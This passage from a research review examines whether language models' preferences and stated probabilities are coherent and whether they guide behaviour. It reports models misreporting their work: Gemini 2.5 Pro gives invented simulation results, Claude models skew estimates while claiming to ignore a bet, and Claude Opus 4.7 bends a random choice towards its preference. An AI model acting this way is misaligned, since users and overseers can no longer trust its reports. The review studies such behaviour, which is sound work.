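In one case, GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. But it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. No single ranking can make each of these three choices more likely than its alternative, however much randomness there is in the model's choices.

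A chooser with a single ranking can still violate the rule if the noise in its utilities differs between outcomes, as *Utility Engineering* allows. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and the utility of A has a standard deviation of 3, while those of B and C hardly vary. The chooser will pick B over C almost every time and A over B 63 percent of the time. The rule requires it to pick A over C almost every time, but it does so only 75 percent of the time. Its more likely choices still follow the ranking A, B, C, so there is no cycle. The excess violations therefore refute a single ranking with uniform noise, but refuting one with noise that differs between outcomes requires cycles like the one about the athlete.

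Chawla and colleagues then fitted a model in which each answer comes from one of up to five rankings, selected at random with fixed weights. Within a ranking, each item i has a score θ(i), and the probability of choosing i over j is

α / 2 + (1 − α) / (1 + e<sup>θ(j) − θ(i)</sup>)

where α is the share of answers that amount to a coin toss. This resembles a committee that sends a different member to answer each question. As Goldstein's example showed, a mixture of consistent rankings can produce a cycle in the majority of answers.

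They summarised each result as an effective number of rankings, which is 2 when two rankings have equal weight and closer to 1 when one of them has most of the weight. On the dilemmas about the runaway car, the number was 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, and 2.6 for answers collected from people. About 59 percent of the weight in people's answers went to a ranking that favoured children and pregnant women, and 26 percent to one that favoured law-abiding people of high status, such as doctors and executives. Gemma 4 31B's single ranking resembled the first of these.

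A model's choices can fit several rankings without the model having several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B had an effective number of 3.0 rankings when it compared the populations of cities, a question of fact on which values shouldn't matter. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States. Two of the rankings, with a combined weight of 41 percent, put it third among the 50 cities, while the dominant one put it 41st. A researcher who saw only the model's choices in a moral dilemma might mistake confusion about the facts for a conflict of values.

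The evidence for the mixture is strongest on the moral dilemmas and half-lives, where it predicted choices about new pairs noticeably better than a single ranking did. On jokes and cities, the advantage was small or absent, even though the fit assigned several rankings to most models. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish several rankings from noise that affects related items together. In tests on simulated data, the method recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five. It also doesn't account for the instructions or the order of the options, so some of its rankings may only reflect how models respond to one version of the question.

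### What averaging hides

*Do large language models rank moral values?* gives another reason for caution about the mixture. A single ranking fitted the more likely answers in 36 of its 60 sets of choices between moral principles, but a mixture of rankings fitted only 13 sets. A mixture has to match how often a model picks each option, whereas a single ranking with arbitrary noise only has to match which option it picks more often. Suppose a model picks A over B 90 percent of the time and B over C 90 percent of the time. In any mixture that gives those answers, rankings that put A above C must have at least 80 percent of the weight. If the model picks A over C only 60 percent of the time, no mixture of rankings can produce its answers, although its more likely answers all fit the ranking A, B, C.

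This contradicts Chawla and colleagues less than it seems to. They asked whether several rankings predict choices better than one, and a mixture of rankings can do so without fitting every choice probability. The moral study also read each model's probabilities directly, before any reasoning, and analysed each order of the options separately. Reversing the order changed the ranking or which choices broke transitivity in 26 of 30 comparisons. One reversal moved a principle from first to second-last in the ranking made by Grok, an xAI model.

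When the researchers averaged each model's probabilities over all its sets and both orders, the averages for four of the five models fitted both a single ranking and a mixture. Google's Gemini had not fitted a mixture in any of its 12 sets, but its averages did. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings in the individual sets. *Utility Engineering* also averages over the two orders, which is a sensible way to keep a preference for the first option from distorting the utilities, but some contradictions then appear only as uncertainty.

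### Why high scores and frequent violations can both be true

The measured rate of violations depends heavily on how researchers count them. A curve with seven points has six places where it can fall. If each step had an independent 8 percent chance of a fall, about 39 percent of the curves would fail, close to the share Ajayi and colleagues found. The 500 outcomes in *Utility Engineering* make 20.7 million sets of three, so a model with cycles in half a percent of them would still have about 100,000 cycles, and a money pump needs only one.

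Consistency also depends on the kind of choice. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, from July 2026, asked twelve models to choose between investments described only by their expected return and risk. Their choices were perfectly or almost perfectly transitive, as one might expect when every option comes down to two numbers. But moving an investment within the menu could change how much a model valued it, and so could adding a third investment that was clearly worse than one of the others. These effects were small and changed a model's choice only when it was nearly indifferent, so the ranking mostly survived.

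Reasoning appears to reduce violations more generally. In January 2026, Tak and colleagues found that models satisfied the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms more often when they reasoned before answering. With reasoning on, Qwen3-4B, a small model, switched from a sure payment to a gamble almost exactly when the gamble's expected value exceeded the payment. It still strongly preferred bets with known odds to bets with unknown odds, even when it had no reason to expect less from the latter.

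A single utility function approximates the choices of many current models well when the options are far apart in value or easy to compare, but poorly when they are close. A researcher can use it to predict that a model will choose less poverty over a kayak. It is less reliable for estimating exchange rates, because an exchange rate is the point at which a model is indifferent between two options, and near that point the wording of a statement or its place in the list can decide the answer.

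## Do the probabilities that models state fit together?

Probabilities allow a stricter test of coherence than preferences do. To be coherent, a model that gives 40 percent to one range of outcomes and 38 percent to a separate range must give 78 percent to the two combined, whereas coherence doesn't determine how often it should pick a kayak over a horse. Andrews and Sarkar tested fifteen models this way on stock market forecasts.

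### Fourteen questions about one stock

Andrews and Sarkar drew 100 stock-days, each a combination of a stock and a date in late 2025. They showed each model the stock's previous 60 daily returns, in units of their standard deviation, without naming the company. The next day's return could fall into one of four ranges: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and 1 or above. These ranges can be combined into 14 events, leaving out the impossible event and the certain one. They asked about each event in a separate session, as if 14 users had each asked one question.

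Let p<sub>i</sub> be the model's probability for event i, and let b<sub>i</sub> be the number of $1 tickets on that event that a bettor buys from the model, which is negative if the bettor sells. For each possible outcome, let w<sub>i</sub> be 1 if event i happens and 0 if it doesn't. The arbitrage profit is

the largest value, over all bets with |b<sub>1</sub>| + … + |b<sub>n</sub>| ≤ 1, of the smallest value, over all outcomes, of Σ b<sub>i</sub>(w<sub>i</sub> − p<sub>i</sub>)

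The bettor therefore picks the bets with the best worst-case result. In an example that Andrews and Sarkar chose for being particularly incoherent, the model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The bettor buys a third of a ticket on each narrow range for a total of 26.11 cents and sells a third of a ticket on the wide range for 27.22 cents. If the return lands in the wide range, the bettor collects a third of a dollar and pays out the same amount. Otherwise, no ticket pays out. Either way the bettor keeps 1.11 cents, so the arbitrage profit is about 0.011.

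The same number measures how far the model's answers are from the nearest coherent forecast. Raising the first two probabilities by about 0.011 and lowering the third by the same amount makes them coherent, and no smaller adjustment would. The guaranteed profit can't exceed this distance. Suppose some coherent forecast differs from the model's by at most d on every event. Any set of bets has an expected profit of zero at the coherent forecast's prices. The model's prices are better for the bettor by at most d per ticket, so one unit of bets can't guarantee more than d. A standard theorem in game theory shows that the bettor can always guarantee a profit equal to the smallest such d.

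GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was the most coherent of the fifteen, with an average profit of 0.0021. Rounding answers to four decimal places, as the prompt asked, accounts for at most 0.00005 of that. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, at 0.199, nearly a hundred times higher. On an average stock-day, changing each of GPT-OSS-120B's answers by at most about a fifth of a percentage point would make them coherent. For Mistral Small 3.2, at least one answer would have to change by about 20 points, so the corrected answers could hardly be called the model's forecast.

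More coherent models were also more accurate. The rankings by arbitrage profit and by Brier score had a correlation of 0.91, though the Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216 because the next day's stock returns are so hard to predict. If returns followed a standard bell curve, a forecaster who knew only that would expect to score about 0.205. Some of the newer models may also have seen the later prices in training, which could improve their accuracy. The correlation is impressive for a test that can be run without knowing the outcomes, but it comes from fifteen models and one kind of question.

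Andrews and Sarkar also asked GPT-OSS-120B about single trading days two, five and ten years ahead. They found average profits between 0.007 and 0.008, so they could find contradictions in forecasts that nobody can grade for years.

### Linked events and stray remarks

The models' probabilities contradicted one another more when the questions were more closely related. Asking more questions can never lower the arbitrage profit, because the bettor can ignore the extra tickets, so Andrews and Sarkar compared sets of equal size. Each set contained the four ranges for stock A and four questions about stocks A and B together. In a "linked" set, the four joint questions divided one of A's ranges according to B's return, so their probabilities had to add up to the probability of that range. In a "dispersed" set, each joint question concerned a different range of A, so its probability only had to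 be no higher than that range's. The profit was 0.0010 higher for linked sets than for dispersed ones. In a similar comparison across two days, the difference was 0.0021, as much as GPT-OSS-120B's entire original score.

Remarks with no bearing on the stock also had large effects. Andrews and Sarkar added one of seven short notes from the person asking, and the worst increased the profit roughly tenfold. Even "I had coffee this morning" or a mention that the person's phone battery was at 70 percent made the forecasts less coherent. The worst notes were an expression of optimism and an admission that the person knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of "around 70%".

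Each note appeared in all 14 questions, so the forecasts' disagreement can't be explained by some questions having the note and others lacking it. But a note that pulls every answer towards the same number can still create contradictions. Suppose it moves each answer a tenth of the way towards 70 percent. A forecast of 40 percent for a rise becomes 43, and a forecast of 60 percent for no rise becomes 61. The two now add up to 104 percent, which is worth 0.02 to a bettor. Even if a user's optimism is weak evidence about the stock, a coherent forecaster would lower the chance of no rise by as much as it raised the chance of a rise.

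Relevant information also made the forecasts less coherent, slightly when the company was named and much more when a real headline about it was added. A forecaster who uses the news might still predict better than one who ignores it, so this isn't necessarily a reason to withhold headlines.

### Contradictions that repeat

Most of GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence was stable, rather than a result of the randomness in how models pick their words. When Andrews and Sarkar asked it every question five times, 95 percent of the answers were identical on all five passes. The other 5 percent could still have had a large effect, since one stray answer among 14 is enough for a Dutch book, but the profit fell only modestly when they averaged the five passes before computing it. Li and colleagues also found mostly stable incoherence in Jev, the commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. Its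 probabilities for a statement and its negation missed adding up to 1 by about five times as much as random variation between repeats would explain.

The contradiction in the stock example may have come from a miscount of numbers in the prompt rather than from conflicting opinions about tomorrow. The model had seen 60 past returns, and its probabilities of 0.4000, 0.3833 and 0.8167 equal 24/60, 23/60 and 49/60. It seems to have counted how many returns fell into each range and reported the share, but 24 and 23 add up to 47, not 49. Two other results fit this explanation. The forecasts became more coherent when Andrews and Sarkar supplied the correct counts, and much less coherent when they told the model to do the counting itself and then apply its judgement.

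Earlier models had shown a different pattern, one that people also show. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and two versions of Llama 2 about 24 pairs of events in 2025, such as rainy and cold weather in England. They combined the answers into sums that should equal zero. One was the probability of A, plus that of "B but not A", minus that of "A or B". This sum has one more positive term than negative, and it tended to come out above zero. Sums with two more positive terms than negative were further above zero, and sums with equal numbers of each were close to zero.

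Zhu and Griffiths explain it with a theory of human judgement in which a person draws N imagined samples of an event and combines them with a prior expectation that favours middling probabilities. If θ is the underlying probability and β is the strength of that expectation, the average stated probability is

(Nθ + β) / (N + 2β)

With N = 8 and β = 1, the formula becomes 0.8θ + 0.1. Suppose the underlying probabilities are 0.3 for rain, 0.2 for cold without rain, and 0.5 for rain or cold. The stated probabilities are then 0.34, 0.26 and 0.50. The first two add up to 0.60 instead of 0.50, even though the underlying probabilities are coherent. A researcher who knew N and β could recover them by reversing the formula. So incoherent answers don't prove that a model lacks coherent beliefs.

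The evidence for this theory is weaker than the evidence for the pattern it explains. Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that a rival theory, in which random noise corrupts the samples, fits the models' answers about as well. They also note that someone who answered 0.5 to everything would show a similar pattern. Jev's tendency to overrate single labels offers a partial test. With three possible labels, its average for a single one was 0.380 instead of 1/3, and its average for "one of the other two" was about 0.624 instead of 2/3. Both averages were roughly a quarter of the way from the correct value to 0.5, as the theory predicts. But its average for "not this label", which describes the same event as "one of the other two", was 0.674, almost exactly right. A pull towards 0.5 can't explain why only one of the two wordings was affected.

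Training on text may explain some of the sensitivity to wording. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, considers training data in which half the writers assert a claim and half deny it, each group in a different style. If 70 percent of formal text comes from writers who assert the claim and 70 percent of casual text from writers who deny it, a model that predicts this text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 0.7 when a question is formal and 0.3 when it is casual. A bettor can then buy a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true for 30 cents in casual language, sell it for 70 cents in formal language, and keep 40 cents whether or not the claim is true. The model has predicted the text correctly, because style is evidence of who is writing, but style isn't evidence about the claim. Developers train chatbots further, so the argument applies most directly to models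 trained only to predict text.

### Asking everything at once

A model with stable contradictions may still be able to do better. When Andrews and Sarkar gave GPT-OSS-120B all 14 questions in a single query, the arbitrage profit fell almost to zero, leaving about as much as rounding would produce. Asking about an event and its opposite together also made the probabilities more consistent, but pairing events with no such simple relation made them less consistent.

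In October 2026, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, reported a similar contrast on political, economic and other forecasts. They tested three rules: an event and its negation must add up to 1, a stronger claim can't be more probable than a weaker one, and two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability. These are some of the answers that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave in separate conversations:

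| First question | Answer | Second question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will a Democrat win the 2028 US presidential election? | 50% | Will someone who is not a Democrat win it? | 55% |
| Will Nvidia's shares close below $150 on any day in 2026? | 80% | Will they close below $140? | 90% |
| Will direct conflict between India and Pakistan kill at least 1,000 people before 2027? | 3% | Will the death toll reach four figures? | 10% |

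Filbry and colleagues tested three models, and for almost every pairing of model and rule, more than half of the scenarios contained a violation. When they asked the same questions within one conversation, the rate fell to 10 percent for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

The rates for separate conversations make the models look worse than the arbitrage profits do, because Filbry and colleagues counted any discrepancy, however small, and let the models pick words partly at random. Some of their paired descriptions also differ in meaning. For example, a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, so a model could reasonably give those two events different probabilities. The answers in the table can't be explained in these ways.

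Jev didn't benefit from getting related questions together. When Li and colleagues sent it all ten questions about an item in one request, its answers changed no more than when the researchers repeated a request. This may be because Jev handles each question in a request separately, whereas GPT-OSS-120B can work through the list before it answers, and models in a conversation can read their earlier replies.

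The method researchers use to extract a probability can also change whether a model is too reluctant or too willing to say yes. Li and colleagues tried two methods on Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from Alibaba. When they read the probability the model assigned to "yes" as its next word, it rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 cases. When they asked it to write the probability down, it rejected both in only 10 cases and accepted both in 47. According to Li and colleagues, GPT-5's probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to almost exactly 1 in a comparison with human judges.

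### Changing the forecast when evidence arrives

A set of probabilities can be coherent at each moment and still respond badly to evidence. Under Bayes' rule, new evidence should multiply the odds of one hypothesis against another by how many times more likely that evidence is if the first is true than if the second is.

In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) tested whether models trained only to predict text update their probabilities as Bayes' theorem requires. They measured the probability a model gave to "Jane Austen" or "William Shakespeare" as the end of the sentence "My favourite author is", before and after the speaker mentioned liking social observers. They then compared the change with the one implied by the model's own probabilities for the remark. Changes usually went in the right direction but were too small in every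 model. In a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, one of the better performers, evidence that should have multiplied the odds by 100 multiplied them by about 9 on average. Imran and colleagues caution that the probability of a string of words may not be a good stand-in for a belief, and in this test it is at best a belief about what an imaginary speaker will say next.

Filbry and colleagues gave chatbots a problem with a known answer. They invented protein names, told the model how each protein's properties were distributed, and asked it to identify a sample from a series of measurements. In one case with four proteins that were equally likely beforehand, the measurement was about 29 times as probable for one protein as for another, and practically ruled out the other two. Bayes' rule therefore gives the first two proteins probabilities of 0.967 and 0.033. Gemma 4 31B answered 0.643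 and 0.357 when it had to reply immediately, and gave the correct figures when it could reason first.

They also had models play Twenty Questions, and compared the models' probabilities with those implied by the models' own judgements. Suppose a model thinks the answer to each of two questions would be "yes" with probability 0.9 for an otter, but with probability 0.9 for the first and 0.3 for the second for a duck. If it considered the two animals equally likely at first, it should consider the otter three times as likely as the duck after two yeses, since 0.81 is three times 0.27. Without reasoning, models drifted far from their own implied odds after a few questions, and in both games they ended up giving the right answer a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal reasoner did. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions, and it matched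 the ideal reasoner in the protein game.

A harder version of the protein game had no exact formula, so solving it required a computer simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this but could not run code. In one case it described a simulation anyway and reported invented results, giving 0.847 to a protein whose correct probability was 0.261. Its four probabilities added up to 1, so no bettor could have made a Dutch book against it. When Filbry and colleagues let it run code, it wrote a correct simulation and answered 0.266.

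These results show that recent models can apply Bayes' rule when they have the numbers and the means to calculate. That is useful for a scientific assistant, but it is little evidence about whether a model also follows Bayes' rule when it updates its opinions on Taiwan or Tesla, because nobody supplies the numbers for those questions.

### Which answers are the belief?

GPT-OSS-120B gave two sets of answers to the same 14 questions, and only one set was coherent. One interpretation is that the coherent set shows what the model really believes. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, borrow a distinction from cognitive science between competence, an underlying ability, and performance, what someone does on a given occasion. A fluent speaker sometimes garbles a sentence, and a model that contradicts itself may likewise be able to answer coherently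 but have been confused by the wording. On this reading, asking all the questions together removes the confusion and reveals the model's competence.

Coherence within a single list is easy to produce. A model given all 14 events at once can choose any four numbers that add up to 1, one for each range, and add them together to get the rest. The list shows that the model can combine probabilities correctly, but not that it had those four numbers in any sense before it was given the list. The same applies to a conversation in which a model gives 50 percent for a Democrat and then, with that answer in its context, gives 50 percent for everyone else.

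Agreement between separate sessions is better evidence of a settled estimate, because a model can't adjust its answers to match ones it hasn't seen. GPT-OSS-120B's answers nearly agreed across 14 sessions, which may be better evidence than the perfect agreement of the list. But if the model was counting past returns, it was repeating a procedure from session to session. One could call this a belief that tomorrow will resemble the last 60 days, though a remark about coffee can disturb it.

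Someone who just needs a forecast can sensibly ask a model about all the related events at once, since the answers will at least not contradict one another. A better test of the model's beliefs would use two overlapping lists of events, such as one about tomorrow and another about tomorrow and the day after. Even if each list were coherent on its own, the model might give a different chance of a rise tomorrow in each, and a bettor could then profit by buying at the lower price and selling at the higher.

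## Do measured preferences and beliefs guide what models do?

When a model picks one outcome over another in a questionnaire, we learn how it answers questions of that kind. It has a preference in the full sense only if the same ranking shapes what it does elsewhere. GPT-4o's exchange rates between lives in different countries would matter much more if they affected its advice to an aid agency than if they affected only its choices between "A" and "B". Similarly, a model's probabilities might be perfectly coherent and still not affect its decisions.

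### Offering models what they prefer

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) gave seven models forced choices between outcomes and fitted utilities to each model's choices, much as Mazeika and colleagues had done. The outcomes were political policies and the rescue of various numbers of animals or of people from particular religions or countries. The fitted rankings predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices. Zhou and Ackerman then offered each model outcomes it had ranked high or low as a reward for good work.

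Each model then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For each pair of entries, one prompt named an outcome from the top third of that model's ranking and the other named one from the bottom third. For example, DeepSeek V3.2's favourite outcomes included saving 1,000 Christians, and its least favourite included saving one Hindu. Three other language models judged the entries without seeing the promised outcomes.

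These are the results of that comparison and four others, leaving out ties:

| Comparison | Wins for the first prompt | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6 |
| Instruction to try hard against no such instruction | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8 |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7 |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3 |
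| High-ranked outcome against help for a children's hospital | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4 |

No model did reliably better work for high-ranked outcomes on any of the four tasks. Larger gaps in utility didn't reliably help either.

One possible explanation is that the models were already doing their best, since an agent that wanted both outcomes and lost nothing by working hard should do its best for either. The models hadn't reached a ceiling on quality, because the instruction to try hard improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. High-ranked outcomes produced no better work than the children's hospital prompt, while adding the instruction to that prompt produced clearly better work. This doesn't show that the models had been holding back, because the instruction also changes what the user seems to want. For example, it made the reports on technical failures 66 words longer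 on average, and the judges tended to prefer longer reports.

Another possibility is that the models didn't believe the promise. In a control with harmful causes, they did worse work even after Zhou and Ackerman removed outright refusals, so they do react to what the prompt says about the sponsor. But a model could do worse work on any request that mentions a harmful cause, whether or not it believes that money will be paid. Letting the models reason before writing the essays made no difference.

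The models may also have considered the outcome irrelevant to the task. The essay prompt told them to "focus solely on the essay topic", which a conscientious writer could take as a reason to ignore the sponsor. None of the controls rules this out. A professional translator would probably take the same care whichever of two charities received the fee, even if she preferred one of them. But if she believed that a thousand lives depended on her winning, we would expect that to make some difference to her work.

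Zhou and Ackerman conclude that these preferences don't serve as incentives. That is right or very nearly right for writing quality in these seven models, since the interval is consistent with at most a small effect. But they didn't test the most capable models available, and preferences might influence things other than writing quality.

### Advice, refusals and test scores

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* that preferences predicted some behaviour in five leading models. They measured each model's preferences among 72 entities in two ways, which agreed closely, and then had simulated users ask for advice about donations. Although nobody had told the models to act on their preferences, all five tended to recommend the entities they preferred, and they refused more often to give advice when the entities ranked low.

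But "Which of these should I donate to?" is nearly the same question as "Which of these do you prefer?" The result shows that a model's ranking holds up in a different setting, but it's weak evidence that the ranking guides what the model does in a different kind of activity.

In a more demanding test, Slama and colleagues told the models that their work would benefit one of the entities and gave them 9,427 yes-or-no questions from the BoolQ benchmark. Two models were slightly more accurate when working for entities they preferred, one was slightly less accurate, and two showed no reliable difference. In one of the first two, accuracy rose from 88.9 percent for the least preferred entities to 89.5 percent for the most preferred, or about 64 more correct answers. They detected no effect on longer tasks that required web searches, programming or hacking, but warn that they ran too few trials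 to find a small one.

Refusal results on the yes-or-no questions were also mixed. One model refused more often when the work would benefit an entity it ranked low, and another did the opposite. When the first model ranked the entity low, it was also more likely to object that answering would be cheating. If the ranking caused those refusals, that explanation would have misled users.

Slama and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak effects on performance. Training models to be helpful may suppress preferences that would otherwise affect their work, or the rankings may be shallow associations that the models learned from text and that never had much influence. The first would be more worrying, because the preferences might reappear in ambiguous situations or in models with less of this training.

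### When a task leaves the answer open

The strongest evidence that measured preferences affect behaviour comes from *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), which asked models to rate 100 leisure activities from 0 to 100. In separate conversations, a user asked the model to choose between two of the activities at random. GPT-5.5 picked activities more often the higher it had rated them, with a correlation of 0.82.

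Giving GPT-5.5 a tool that returned the exact time, which it could have used as a source of randomness, reduced the correlation to 0.53. A coin-flipping tool reduced it to 0.14. The clock left more room for bias because models often decided what the digits meant only after seeing them. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 had rated climbing Mount Baldy at 73 and an evening at a nightclub at 20.5. In one run, it got Mount Baldy by letting an even number stand for it. In another, the same rule would have given the nightclub, so the model used a different rule that gave Mount Baldy again.

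The ratings might reflect what a model thinks is good for the user rather than what it likes. Betley and colleagues collected separate ratings of how good each activity would be for the user, and these usually explained the picks less well than the original ratings did. But the two sets of ratings were too similar for the researchers to rule out this explanation.

Models also skewed factual estimates toward outcomes that helped a good cause. In a test by Betley and colleagues, a user asked how many spots there are on all living giraffes and mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. The researchers set the threshold at the model's own typical answer and varied which side was the good one, so an unbiased model would land on the good side half the time. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so about 90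 percent of the time, and GPT-5.6 58 percent of the time. Claude models often revised their assumptions until the total crossed the threshold, while claiming to ignore the bet.

In a smaller experiment, Betley and colleagues measured effort directly. They told models to send bitcoin to a recipient using a tool. The tool always returned an error, and they counted how many times each model tried before giving up. Models tried more times for recipients they had said they liked, with correlations of 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This seems to contradict Zhou and Ackerman, but the experiment covered fewer than 20 recipients. Also, a model with doubts about a recipient might use the error as an excuse to stop, which is closer to refusing than to making less effort.

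The studies may disagree partly because they used different models. Their tasks also left different amounts to the model's discretion. A user who asks for a random choice or a rough estimate will accept many answers, and a request to send money doesn't specify how many times to retry, so a preference can affect these choices without making the work visibly worse. In the writing competition, a model could help its preferred cause only by writing better than it otherwise would have. If this difference between tasks helps explain the disagreement, measured preferences are most likely to affect advice, estimates and close judgements, where users would also find the influence hard to notice.

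### Whether stated probabilities explain decisions

For beliefs, the question is whether a model's decisions are consistent with the probabilities it states. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, gave models descriptions of patients and asked how likely each patient was to have a certain condition. In separate sessions, they asked the models to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision. They then compared the answers with whether each patient had the condition.

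If the stated probability reflects all the model's information relevant to the decision, then among patients given the same probability, its decisions should not help predict who is ill. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30 percent chance of heart disease, diagnoses it in 40 of them and rules it out in the other 60. If 30 percent of each group has the disease (12 of the 40 and 18 of the 60), the model may have been choosing more or less at random between options it treated as equally good. If 60 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second have it (24 of the 40 and 6 of the 60), the model was using information that its stated probability left out.

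Yamin and colleagues also tested whether decisions move in the right direction. As the stated probability of a condition rises, a model's choices should shift towards actions that are better for patients who have it. The researchers had a computer search for any set of values that would make all the shifts go the right way, so they didn't have to assume how much the model valued each action.

They proved that a model passes both tests if and only if a nearly rational agent that believed the stated probabilities could have made the same decisions. Such an agent favours better options but may choose with some randomness. The proof requires that the value of an action depend only on whether the patient has the condition. Without that restriction, any set of decisions would fit some utility function, as with Shah's twitching robot.

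The tests covered four medical problems and four models, counting GPT-5 with high reasoning and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning separately. All 16 combinations of model and problem failed the first test, though the failures were small for the stronger models. Adding the model's decision to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by about 5 percent on average for both DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 with high reasoning, compared with 15 percent for Llama 4 Scout. On the second test, nine combinations clearly passed, one clearly failed, and six were inconclusive.

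Yamin and colleagues note that a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could pass both tests, so passing them wouldn't prove that a model holds the beliefs it reports. The team also checked whether each model's probability for a condition equalled the weighted average of the probabilities it would give after learning a further fact, as the rules of probability require. Models that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well on this one. A model can therefore act on its stated probabilities even when they are incoherent, which coherence requirements alone would miss.

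The same approach can reveal preferences. If a model diagnoses an illness whenever its stated probability is above 20 percent, it treats a missed illness as four times as bad as a false alarm, because 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) estimated such ratios from models' decisions and then asked the models to state their own. All of the models had trouble describing the ratio that explained their decisions and adopting a ratio that a user specified. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) likewise found that models behave as if guided by priorities that they can only partly report. A hospital would therefore learn more about how a model weighs false alarms by studying its diagnoses than by asking it.

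### When a preference counts as a motive

A measured preference is a good candidate for a motive if it predicts behaviour that researchers didn't use to measure it, in situations where nobody has asked the model what it prefers. Preferences inferred from behaviour may predict such behaviour better than those from questionnaires. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, had models play three games in which each player's interests conflicted with the group's. Standard preference tests didn't consistently predict how the models would play. But a utility function fitted to a model's play in one game, allowing for short-sighted planning and other lapses, helped to predict play in the others. So a model that doesn't act on its questionnaire answers may still have preferences that the questionnaire didn't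 detect.

Predicting a model's behaviour from its answers doesn't show that the measured preference guides the behaviour, because something else might cause both. For example, a model might rate a charity highly and recommend it simply because its training data praised that charity. The evidence would be stronger if the model reached the same outcome by different means when circumstances changed, as Claude Opus 4.7 did when it switched rules to keep Mount Baldy. It would be stronger still if researchers changed the preference, by further training or by altering the model's internal activity, and the behaviour changed with it. Slama and colleagues acknowledge that their results are only correlations.

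Internal evidence has to pass a similar test. A probe that predicts which tasks a model will choose may only be detecting that a task involves mathematics, which the model likes. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, a post on LessWrong, proposes changing the context so that the model prefers different tasks. If the probe tracks how the model evaluates a task, and not just the task's subject, its output should change with the model's preferences.

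An agent's motives also show in what it will give up, but it isn't obvious what counts as a sacrifice for a language model. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) measures effort by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) a model produces, but cautions that this may not capture exertion in a model, if models exert themselves at all. Breaking an instruction is easier to recognise as a sacrifice, at least for a model that normally follows instructions. By that standard, the preferences that bias supposedly random choices are fairly plausible motives, since the models acted on them after a user had explicitly told them not to. The rankings of nationalities and religions in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment are much less plausible as motives, even though they predict the models' choices on the questionnaire almost perfectly.

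## Does coherence grow with scale, reasoning and training?

To predict how future AI systems will behave, we need to know whether coherence grows as models get larger, reason for longer and receive more training. Mazeika and colleagues found that the more capable a model is, the better a utility function fits its preferences, although later studies found a weaker link between fit and model size. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele and colleagues found that models made less consistent mistakes when they reasoned for longer, and that larger models didn't reliably make more consistent ones. This seems closer to the opposite result, but the consistency of a model's mistakes can rise or fall whether or not the model obeys the axioms of decision theory, so both findings may be right.

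### Splitting an error in two

Hägele and colleagues put the same question to a model many times and split its error into two parts. Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right answer. Variance is how widely its answers scatter around their own average. With squared errors, the parts add up exactly:

error = bias² + variance

Error-incoherence is the fraction of a model's error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if its answers vary but are right on average.

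Suppose the right answer to a multiple-choice question is A, and a model answers A six times in ten and B four times. Its average answer is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, where a perfect model would have 1 and 0, so the squared bias is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. Each wrong attempt has a squared error of 2, because it misses A by 1 and overrates B by 1. The average error is therefore 0.8, which leaves 0.48 for the variance. Here are three models that answer the question ten times:

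| Answers | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B ten times | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0 |
| A six times, B four times | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.6 |
| A nine times, B once | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

The model that is nearly always right has the highest error-incoherence, so a high score doesn't mean a model is unreliable. Researchers also need to know the right answer to measure error-incoherence, which they don't need to measure the arbitrage profit.

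### Longer reasoning

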